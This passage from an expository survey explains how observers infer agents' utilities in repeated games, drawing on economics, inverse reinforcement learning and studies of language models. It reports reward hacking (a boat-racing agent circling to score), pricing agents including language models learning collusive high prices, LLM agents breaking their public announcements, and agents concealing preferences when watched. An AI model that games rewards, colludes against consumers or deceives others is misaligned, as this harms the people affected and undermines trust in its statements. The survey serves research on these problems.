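Sometimes the agent hides nothing, but its user has given it false preferences. Advertisers, for example, often enter the value of a click into software that bids for them, and the value they enter may be false. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each report a utility function to a no-regret learner and then let the learners play. A false report may serve a user better than an honest one, even though each agent does well for the preferences it receives, because the report also changes what the other agents learn to do.

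The main example is a Cournot game with two firms. The price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 0.5 per unit. The agents' average output approaches the equilibrium for whatever costs the firms report. The table shows the results, with profits calculated from the true cost.

| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
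|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If firm 2 is honest, firm 1 does best to report a cost of 0.375. Its agent then produces more than the true cost justifies, and firm 2's agent learns to produce less. When both firms misreport, each reports 0.4 in equilibrium, and they earn less than if both had been honest.

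An observer who assumed that these agents had low regret would correctly infer that they are using a cost of 0.4, but the firms' true cost is 0.5. At the price of 0.6, each firm would seem to make 0.2 per unit, twice its true margin. Honest firms with a cost of 0.4 and strategic firms with a cost of 0.5 would produce the same outputs, so more data from this market would not distinguish them.

Users can have a reason to misreport even in games where one action is always best. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with such an action gains from misreporting whenever committing to a different strategy would lead to a better outcome, provided the software accepts a wide enough range of reports. One round of the running example gives no such reason, because the other player defects whatever the first one commits to. In related work on auctions, they found that users prefer to report honestly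 when the winner pays its own bid, and to misreport when the winner pays the second-highest bid. Analysts would usually feel safest inferring values from bids in the second kind of auction, because someone bidding directly has no reason to lie.

### Limits on memory and randomness

An agent with limited memory is easier to predict. Suppose its rule has three internal states, each with a fixed action, and moves between them according to whether the opponent cooperates or defects. There are 18³ = 5,832 ways to write such a rule. An observer can give each the same prior probability, which guarantees the grain of truth and limits the total error to at most ln 5,832, or 8.7 nats. With ten states the limit rises to 53 nats. This limit applies only to predictions, since many utility functions can lead to the same rule.

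Profiting from concealment may also require a steady supply of randomness. Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada studied zero-sum games with a limit on a player's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its whole strategy is. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the player can't secure more in the long run than it could with predictable actions. In the matching game with two equally likely states, a player can hide the state by ignoring it, but needs a fresh coin toss every round to secure 1/4. If it ran out of coin tosses, the opponent could predict its actions and hold it to 0, even without learning the state.

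### When concealment pays

Whether an agent has a reason to conceal its preferences depends on what the observer will do with them. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a regulator who estimates a person's profile from their choices and sets a payment for choosing a sustainable option. A person can imitate another profile to get a better payment, but must then make choices that suit someone else. The advantage of manipulation is the extra utility gained by imitating, measured by the person's true preferences.

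A simple version of the comparison shows how an observer can discourage concealment. Suppose an agent loses c in each of the n rounds it spends imitating another type, and gains g in every round after the observer reaches the wrong conclusion. Imitation pays if

δⁿ ≥ c/(c + g).

Suppose a competition authority watches a petrol station for n days and then sets a permanent price cap based on the station's apparent costs. If pretending to have high costs loses the station $20 a day during the review and gains it $20 a day afterwards, then with a daily discount factor δ of 0.99 it will pretend for up to 68 days. If pretending loses it $60 a day, it will do so for at most 28. The authority can therefore lengthen the review or study situations in which high-cost and low-cost stations would lose the most by imitating each other. It can also reduce the later gain g, for instance by promising not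 to base the cap on what it observes, though the station has to believe the promise.

Concealment is more likely when the agent is patient and the observer would gain at its expense. One sign of concealment is that the agent gives up payoff in the current round by ignoring something it evidently knows, as the informed player does in the matching game. Another is that its behaviour changes when the observer's opinion stops mattering, such as in a known last round or after the authority has fixed the cap. Both signs have innocent explanations. For example, a player who was cooperating only to avoid punishment would also change its behaviour in the last round.

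Comparing watched with unwatched play is a more direct test, but only if the agent can tell when it is being watched. An agent that is never sure may always behave as if it were, and its play would then be the same in both conditions whether or not it was hiding anything.

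## Learned agents whose training reward was imperfectly specified

An observer may be unsure what a trained agent's utility function is even if the agent conceals nothing, because "utility function" can mean several things. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. The designer chooses a reward that they hope will produce a certain behaviour. If they choose poorly, the designer's aim, the reward and the agent's later behaviour can each suggest a different utility function.

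### Four meanings of an agent's utility

A trained agent's "utility" may mean what the designer wanted, the reward the designer wrote down, the reward the agent received in training, or the objective that best predicts its behaviour in new situations.

Suppose a designer trains an agent to play the running example with α = 1 and δ = 0.9. She wants to maximise the two players' combined payoff. She specifies the agent's own payoff as the reward, expecting this to be enough to make it cooperate. Human raters do the scoring, but they misread her instructions and give the agent a point for every round in which both players make the same move. Three-quarters of the training partners play tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect.

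After training, the agent plays tit-for-tat too. Any of three rewards could have produced this policy: the agent's own payoff, a point for making the same move as the partner, or a point for repeating the partner's last move (or for cooperating in the first round). Against these partners, no policy earns more than tit-for-tat under any of the three. Tit-for-tat gives the agent a payoff of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1 = 7.25. The agent could avoid the loss to defectors by defecting first and then cooperating with partners who had cooperated, but its payoff would be only 6.9.

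The objectives lead to different behaviour when the partner alternates between cooperating and defecting regardless of the agent's moves. The table shows, for each objective, the first four moves of an agent that knows the partner's pattern.

| Objective | Role in the example | First four moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' total payoff | What the designer wanted | Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate, cooperate |
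| The agent's own payoff | What she wrote down | Defect, defect, defect, defect |
| Making the same move as the partner | What the raters rewarded | Cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect |
| Repeating the partner's last move | A possible best predictor | Cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate |

If the agent continues to play tit-for-tat, the last row predicts its moves, although nobody intended, specified or delivered that reward. An observer could not have identified that reward from the training record, because all three rewards fit it. The record does rule out the designer's aim of maximising the total. An agent with that aim would have cooperated even with partners who always defect, since cooperating adds 1 to the total in every round.

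### The written reward as evidence

Designers often specify a reward that does not match what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

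In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the written reward as evidence about the designer's aim, an approach they called inverse reward design. A designer usually has certain situations in mind and picks a reward that would work well in them. The probability that she writes down a particular reward, given her true aim, is therefore proportional to

e^(βV),

where V is how well an agent trained on that reward would serve her true aim in those situations, and β measures how reliably she picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into probabilities for her possible aims.

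Suppose the designer in the example had pictured only partners who play tit-for-tat. All three rewards would then have led to permanent cooperation, worth 20 to the pair, so she could have written down any of them. That she chose the agent's own payoff as the reward is therefore no evidence that she wants the agent to exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally. An agent that reasoned this way would be cautious in situations she hadn't pictured, instead of simply maximizing the written reward.

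### Separating preferences from irrationality

Inverse reward design assumes that designers choose rewards fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot infer preferences from behaviour without some assumption of this kind. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. So even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation could not rule out any reward.

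The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy, because the policy follows from it. But three useless explanations are hardly any longer:

- The agent wants nothing and just follows π.
- The agent gets 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and it maximises its immediate reward. The copying reward in the table is an example.
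- The agent loses 1 whenever it does what π prescribes, and it always picks the action with the worst immediate reward.

A realistic account of a person's preferences needs extra information about their biases, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conclusion but don't prove it.

They also show that any explanation of an agent's behaviour has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite preferences and acts against them. A player who cooperates with a grim opponent may be maximising its payoffs, or its true payoffs may be the negative of these and it may be minimising them. Offering payments can't settle the question, because an agent that works for money might want to avoid money but be bad at doing so.

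One reply is that the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, so the realistic account could be the shortest in some language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but think such a language would have to be contrived. A more useful reply is that people often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that were not learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an algorithm to infer the rest. One proposal they find promising is to start with a planner that is rational apart from random errors and adjust it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

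For trained agents, an observer also has evidence that the theorem leaves out. The developer knows that training favours policies that earn more reward, and can retrain the agent with a different reward to see what changes. This evidence makes the perverse explanations implausible as accounts of training. It doesn't show how the agent will behave with an alternating partner, because training connects the policy to the rewards the agent received, not to rewards in situations the agent never encountered.

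### Errors that leave the inferred reward usable

If every inference needs an assumption about how the agent chooses, the observer needs to know how wrong that assumption can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for three common assumptions, namely that the agent is exactly optimal, that it follows the quantal response formula applied to the long-run value of each action, and that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. They asked whether an observer with unlimited data would infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, or one that ranks every pair of policies correctly.

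| Observer's mistake | Right optimal policies? | Right ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes quantal response with the wrong λ | Yes | Yes |
| Assumes quantal response when the agent errs in some other way but takes the best actions most often | Yes | Not in general |
| Assumes exact optimality when the agent is not exactly optimal | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Assumes the wrong discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
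| Misjudges how actions affect later situations | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row also requires the agent to take every action at least occasionally. The results favour quantal response over exact optimality as a working assumption, but with either one, a wrong discount factor can still lead the observer to infer the wrong utilities.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an almost correct discount factor doesn't guarantee an almost correct inferred reward, although Skalse and Abate had initially expected it to lead to one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated.

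A small error in the assumed discount factor can allow a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of δ = 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.89. If an event gives the agent a reward of 89 now and a penalty of 100 in the next round, the observer calculates its value as zero. The observer can therefore add this event's payoffs to the inferred reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. At the true δ, however, the event has a value of −1. If its payoffs were scaled up enough, this loss would outweigh everything else in the inferred reward, which would still fit the observed behaviour under the assumed δ.

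Repeated games with a simple payoff table are less exposed to this problem. The payoffs are usually the same in every round and only a few are unknown, so the observer cannot add a reward in one round and subtract its repayment in a later one. If players with δ = 0.90 always cooperate, the lower bound on α is 0.20, and an observer who assumed δ = 0.89 would calculate a bound of 0.22. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them.

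In a game, it is harder to judge how actions affect later situations, because the observer must also predict how the opponents will react. For example, an observer might mistake a forgiving opponent for one that plays grim trigger.

### High prices that no reward asked for

Several agents can also settle into a pattern of behaviour that none of their rewards specifies. Pricing software, for instance, usually learns to maximise its own firm's profit. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) calls it algorithmic collusion when independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

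In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, Calvano and colleagues had simulated firms set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each firm's program learned only from that firm's profits and could not communicate with the others. The firms ended up charging high prices.

An observer could misread the rewards behind such prices. In the earlier petrol example, each station earns $50 a day when both charge $2.00. If one station cut its price to $1.90, its profit would rise to $90 and the other's would fall to zero. If the observer assumed that the software maximised only the current day's reward, keeping the high price would suggest that this reward counted each dollar of the rival's profit as worth at least 80 cents of the station's own, when the actual reward might give the rival's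 profit no weight.

Later research found high prices in other settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews simulations in which firms took turns setting prices, saw only imperfect signals of each other's behaviour, or used simpler learning algorithms. It also reports that in local German petrol markets with two firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with the effect coming from the interaction between the programs rather than from either one alone, although field data of this kind can't show how the programs kept prices up.

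Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced the Q-learners with language models. According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents quickly reached high prices without being instructed to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected those prices substantially. Differences between the agents may make such prices less stable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that an agent less patient than its rival has a stronger reason to undercut.

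### Punishment or failure to learn

High prices don't prove that the agents are threatening each other. Suppose a station's software tried $1.90 early in training, when the rival was charging less, and sold almost nothing. Its estimate of the profit at that price would be close to zero. Once both stations charge $2.00 and earn $50 a day, the software may never try $1.90 again, and so never correct that estimate, even though it would now earn $90 a day at that price.

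An observer can distinguish the two explanations by forcing one station to charge $1.90 for a day and then letting both programs continue.

| Observer's test | If punishment sustains the price | If the software failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the rival after the forced cut | It lowers its price for a while, then raises it again | It has no strategic reason to react |
| Add up the first station's profit over the following weeks | Lower than without the cut | Higher |
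| Retrain both programs to care only about the current day | The price falls | The price may stay high |

Suppose the forced cut gains the station $40 on the first day, then starts a three-day price war in which it earns $20 a day instead of $50. The cut lowers the station's total discounted profit if its daily discount factor is above about 0.65. Calvano and colleagues reported this kind of pattern, with a limited period of punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices.

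The rival's reaction alone is weak evidence that it has learned to punish undercutting. A program that loses all its customers for a day may simply lower its estimate of the profit from charging $2.00 and try another price. The total effect on profit is more informative because it shows whether undercutting would have been profitable. The observer should also repeat the test from different starting points, since a Q-learner may behave almost arbitrarily in situations it rarely met in training.

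Other evidence suggests that failure to learn accounts for some of the high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites simulations by Hansen and colleagues with bandit algorithms, which estimate the value of each price without tracking the rival's last move. They can't follow a rule like "cut the price if the rival did", yet they also reached high prices. The review also cites research in which whether the software learned from what other prices would have earned determined whether prices became competitive. This information would correct the mistaken estimate for $1.90.

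When the agents are language models, an observer can also read what they write. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Such text is useful evidence, though it may not describe what determines the model's choice.

### Consistency tests on language models

Most developers train language models first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, so there is no payoff table that their choices should reflect. Researchers have therefore applied revealed preference tests to the models' choices. In a 2023 study described in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, other people and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The tasks used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets.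 In later work by Wen, telling the model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

A model can also be consistent about the options while reacting to things that shouldn't matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) separates coherence about economic content from invariance to irrelevant features, and finds a clear difference between them. Han and colleagues found the same problem when rescaling the payoffs alone changed models' cooperation.

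The order of the options is another irrelevant feature, and researchers usually show each pair in both orders and average the results. But a model that always picks the option listed first will then appear indifferent, as will a model that picks at random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns about this and reports that translating 18 moral dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices. The observer should check the results for each order and language before averaging them.

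### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and estimated utilities for 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so the model prefers x to y with probability

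Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the probability is 84%. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Preference cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how each model trades off one good against another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate these rates, the researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, which turns a modest difference in utility into a large ratio.

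However, the question was ambiguous. The model was asked which state of the world it would prefer, not which group it would save if it could save only one. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria also implies that somebody caught malaria in the United States, which would be surprising and worrying, so a model might prefer to hear about a Nigerian patient without valuing Nigerian lives more. When the question states that the people in the other option die, GPT-4o's rate between American and Japanese lives falls from about six to one to less than two to one. The ranking stays the same, but the numbers are too sensitive to the wording to serve as a general measure of what the model values.

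In another test, Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than an exponential one. For example, if a payoff after t months is worth 1/(1 + 0.1t) as much as one today, the first month's wait reduces its value by 9%, but the eleventh reduces the remaining value by 5%. Most methods for repeated games assume a constant discount factor δ, which implies exponential discounting. The questions were about hypothetical money, so the answers may not describe how the model plays, but the assumption of a constant δ would also need testing.

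### One utility function or several

The fitted model treats inconsistent answers as random variation around one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open language models. In each of four tasks, the language models compared every pair of 50 items, in both orders and under four wordings. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

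If each item has one score and the same kind of noise affects them all, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, the noise can differ between outcomes, so the formula could explain some violations of the rule, but not a cycle like this one.

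Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several consistent rankings and switch between them from one choice to the next. Three rankings are enough to produce a cycle. A model that uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the mixture fitted to people's answers had the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings, compared with 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and one for Gemma 4 31B.

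The extra rankings don't necessarily represent different values. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which don't involve values. The model's errors on those questions may follow several patterns. The method also became less reliable with five rankings in simulated data.

A repeated game could help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model cooperates in 70% of rounds across many ten-round games. If it has one utility function and makes independent errors, it will cooperate in all ten rounds in only about 3% of games. If it picks either a cooperative or a selfish ranking at the start of each game and keeps to it, it will cooperate in all ten rounds in 70% of games. The average over all rounds would be the same in both cases.

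### From stated choices to effort

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked, because a model that only answers questions never has to act on its choices. The models shared several preferences, such as for technical work over real estate and for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of the models' preferences, including one for leisure.

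Choosing a task doesn't show that a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving lives in different groups and about government policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports, supposedly for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing what the writers had been promised.

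| Comparison between two prompts | How often judges preferred the text from the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for extra effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when asked to, so the first result isn't due to a task that left no room for improvement or judges who couldn't see a difference. The fitted utilities predicted answers to similar questions but not effort. Harmful outcomes did reduce the quality of the writing, perhaps because developers train models not to help with them.

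A model's preferences about outcomes can affect its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persist for different lengths of time with a task that leads to a donation, depending on who receives it. Preferences may affect persistence but not writing quality, or the reverse. An observer who wants to predict effort should therefore measure it in a similar task instead of relying on a questionnaire.

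### Plans, announcements and actions

Repeated games allow an observer to compare a model's statements with its actions. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing those of the agents before it, and then chose an action. The study used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times.

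How often the models broke their announcements depended on the game. When all five agents used the same model, the rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama. GPT broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% of the time in one where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward. In the cases with the most broken announcements, the agents had already written the deviation into their private plans more than 90% of the time. But the researchers showed each agent its plan again before it acted, which may have made it more likely to follow through. They also told the agents to maximise their outcome, so the results may reflect that instruction more than any preference the models bring to other tasks.

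An agent that breaks its announcement is not necessarily acting selfishly. In the restaurant game, each agent earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Five GPT agents almost always broke their announcements, ordered the expensive meal and earned 2. Five Llama agents broke theirs slightly more often but averaged 2.99, because they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. An observer who saw only how often the agents broke their announcements would have grouped the two models together, even though they ordered different meals.

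Llama's cheap orders might look like concern for the others. Under Shi and colleagues' payoffs, ordering the expensive meal raises an agent's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each of the other four agents' payoffs by 1.2, whatever they order. An altruist that valued each of the others' payoffs at least about 0.8 times as much as its own would therefore order the cheap meal whoever the others were. A less consistent altruist would order it equally often with any group, if its errors depended only on that round's payoffs.

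Llama behaved differently depending on which models it played with. A single Llama agent that made its announcement first averaged a payoff of 0.82 per round among four GPT agents and 0.02 among four Claude agents. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, these averages imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% and 52% of rounds, respectively. Among other Llamas, it did so in nearly all rounds. Fixed altruism with random errors can't explain this difference.

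Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama trusts announcements and tries to coordinate with them. That fits its behaviour in the mixed groups, where it ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would, but not in the groups of five Llamas, where the agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. The agents could also see what everyone had ordered in earlier rounds, so Llama may have been responding to those orders too. Separating the two influences would require changing the announcements while keeping the past orders the same.

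## Checking an inferred utility on a changed game

People usually want an agent's utility function to predict what the agent will do when the rules, partners or payoffs change. For example, a competition authority that has inferred a petrol station's costs from years of prices may want to know what the station would charge after a merger. A close fit to the old prices is weak evidence that the predicted price is right, because several utility functions may fit the old prices equally well but imply different prices after the merger. Even the correct function may allow several equilibria in the new market. Laboratory researchers can compare an estimate with the payoffs they assigned, but elsewhere nobody knows the true payoffs, so the observer has to check predictions instead.

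### When two explanations disagree

Suppose a game continues after each round with probability 0.9, and a player always cooperates with a partner who plays grim trigger. One explanation is that α = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and another is that α = 1.6 and δ = 0.5. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so both explanations fit the record.

The experimenter then lowers the chance of another round. Each player's δ falls in the same proportion, because δ is the player's patience multiplied by that chance.

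| Chance of another round | If α = 0.6 | If α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | δ = 0.90, cooperates | δ = 0.50, cooperates |
| 0.75 | δ = 0.75, cooperates | δ = 0.42, cooperates |
| 0.6 | δ = 0.60, defects | δ = 0.33, cooperates |
| 0.3 | δ = 0.30, defects | δ = 0.17, defects |

The more patient player stops cooperating first, because it gains less from each round of cooperation. Only the test at 0.6 separates the two explanations, since the player's behaviour at 0.75 or 0.3 would fit both. The observer should therefore work out where the remaining explanations predict different behaviour before choosing the new game.

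It also helps to use a programmed partner. If the partner were human and the prediction failed, the observer wouldn't know whether the utility function was wrong or the players had moved to a different equilibrium, such as permanent defection.

### Inferred payoffs that create new equilibria

A game with payoffs inferred from one equilibrium may have other equilibria that the real game lacks. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies how serious this problem can be. An earlier draft of the paper illustrates it with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. The observer sees both hunting stag and can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The table gives one hunter's payoffs in the true game and in two games that fit this observation.

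| Hunter's choice, partner's choice | True payoff | First inferred payoff | Second inferred payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare, stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hare, hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

In the true game, both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Under the first inferred payoffs it is not, because hunting stag is always better. Under the second, one hunting stag while the other hunts hare becomes an equilibrium. If someone trained software on those payoffs and it settled on that equilibrium, each hunter would get 0 in the true game, and the one hunting hare could get 3 by switching to stag.

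If this mistake continued for ever, that hunter would lose 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9 and 300 at δ = 0.99. Freihaut and Ramponi proved that for any method that accepts a non-constant reward because it fits one observed equilibrium, there is a game in which a player could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − δ) by deviating from the resulting strategies, even if the observer knows the original equilibrium exactly. This gain becomes arbitrarily large only as δ approaches 1. But no loss could grow faster with bounded payoffs, so the result is about as bad as it could be for any given δ.

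One remedy is to accept only payoffs that keep every equilibrium of the true game. However, an observer will rarely have seen all of these equilibria, and computing even one can be intractable. The condition is also too weak by itself because it allows payoffs that add equilibria. In one round of the running example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium at α = 1. At α = 3 it is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual cooperation, so the condition would accept α = 3 when the true value is 1. The observer must therefore also exclude payoffs that add equilibria, and Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for an algorithm that infers payoffs under which the observed equilibrium is the only one.

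Their other remedy applies to players who make quantal response errors, because these players sometimes take actions that a perfect player would avoid. Suppose one hunter has λ = 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, while the other has λ = 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time. If the observer knows both values of λ and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, the choice frequencies give two equations. Solving them shows that stag is worth about 3 more than hare when the partner hunts stag, and hare is worth about 1 more than stag when the partner hunts hare. This excludes both sets of false payoffs. In Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations of simple games, rewards inferred from such play created no new pure-strategy equilibria and were closer to the true rewards.

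This remedy relies on the game having a single equilibrium once players make errors, which is true only if they make enough errors. If both hunters have λ = 1, each hunts stag about 94% of the time in the only equilibrium. At λ = 5, there is also an equilibrium in which both hunt hare more than 99% of the time.

### Choosing interactions that improve predictions

An observer who plays the game can look for information that will matter later. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, judge an inferred reward by how much a player would lose by using it to choose a strategy that the other player then responds to. One application is planning patrols against poachers.

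If rangers divide their time equally between two areas, the risk of being caught makes both areas less attractive by the same amount, so a poacher's choice between them shows only which area has the more valuable animals. The rangers can't tell how much poachers fear being caught, so they can't predict how poachers would respond to a different patrol. If the rangers instead spend 70% of their time in one area, the risk differs between the areas, and the poachers' choices give evidence of how much they fear being caught.

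Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed strategy can guarantee a small loss from relying on the inferred reward. Their method instead chooses informative strategies as it collects data. After K observations, the loss is at most proportional to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes about four times as many observations. The method assumes that the other player follows the quantal response formula and that that player's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

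Changing an agent's partners can serve a similar purpose to changing the game. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) found that placing agents in varied groups makes it possible to separate their own rewards from their concern for others.

### Measuring prediction errors in a laboratory market

Economists who estimate how firms compete often assume, as Liu and Lin do, that firms respond only to the current state of the market, which rules out collusion enforced by punishment. *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition* (Salz and Vespa, 2020) tests how much this assumption distorts predictions.

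Students played in pairs, each running one firm, with δ = 0.8. When both firms were in the market, each student chose a low or a high quantity. Choosing high raised a firm's own profit by A and lowered the other's by 0.6. Each student then decided whether the firm would be in the market in the next round. A firm that left received a random scrap value, and a firm that entered paid 0.15 plus a random fee. A was 0.05, 0.25 or 0.40, and collusion on low quantities could be an equilibrium at the two lower values. Three further versions, one for each value of A, removed the quantity choice and gave students the profits from high quantities, so they couldn't collude. Each of the six versions had three sessions, nearly all with 14 students, who played 16 games.

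Salz and Vespa used entry and exit decisions at one value of A to estimate the payoffs. They then rescaled their estimate of A by the known change to predict what a firm would be worth at another value of A. The table compares these predictions with firm values based on how students behaved at that second value of A.

| A in the original game | A in the changed game | Average error with a quantity choice | Average error without one |
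|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 38% | 41% |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 69% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 65% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 949% | 716% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 622% | 326% |

In the first four rows, the errors are large whether or not students could collude. The enormous errors in the last two rows arise because the estimate of A was too high in the original game. Multiplying it by five or eight implied a market so profitable that no firm would ever leave.

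Collusion did little damage to the predictions because it seldom lasted. When collusion could be an equilibrium, about half of the students attempted it in the first round and slightly more than a quarter succeeded. Successful collusion accounted for about 12% of all quantity choices. Salz and Vespa isolated the one estimate that collusion distorts and found that the added prediction error was at most a third of what full collusion could have caused.

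A larger problem was that students changed state less often than the theory predicted. At A = 0.25 with a quantity choice, a firm should have entered an empty market about half the time, but students entered 34% of the time. A firm alone in the market should have stayed about 70% of the time, but students stayed 88% of the time. This inertia inflated the estimated cost of entry, with the fixed part estimated at around 0.5 instead of 0.15. Adding a perceived cost of switching to the model brought the estimates closer to the truth and often reduced the prediction errors.

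The experiment gives some support to ignoring history in markets where firms, like the students, can't communicate. Firms in an organised cartel might collude for much longer. The changed games also showed that the estimated entry cost was wrong, an error unrelated to the assumption being tested. An economist with only the original entry and exit data would not have known about it.

### Estimating payoffs and strategies together

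Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, set up the estimation as a contest in which one side chooses payoff parameters to minimise the observed players' possible gains from deviating, and the other looks for the deviations that gain the most. The total gain is the same quantity as Feik and colleagues' suboptimality loss. Under suitable conditions on the payoffs, an algorithm that adjusts both sides step by step finds fitting parameters in polynomial time.

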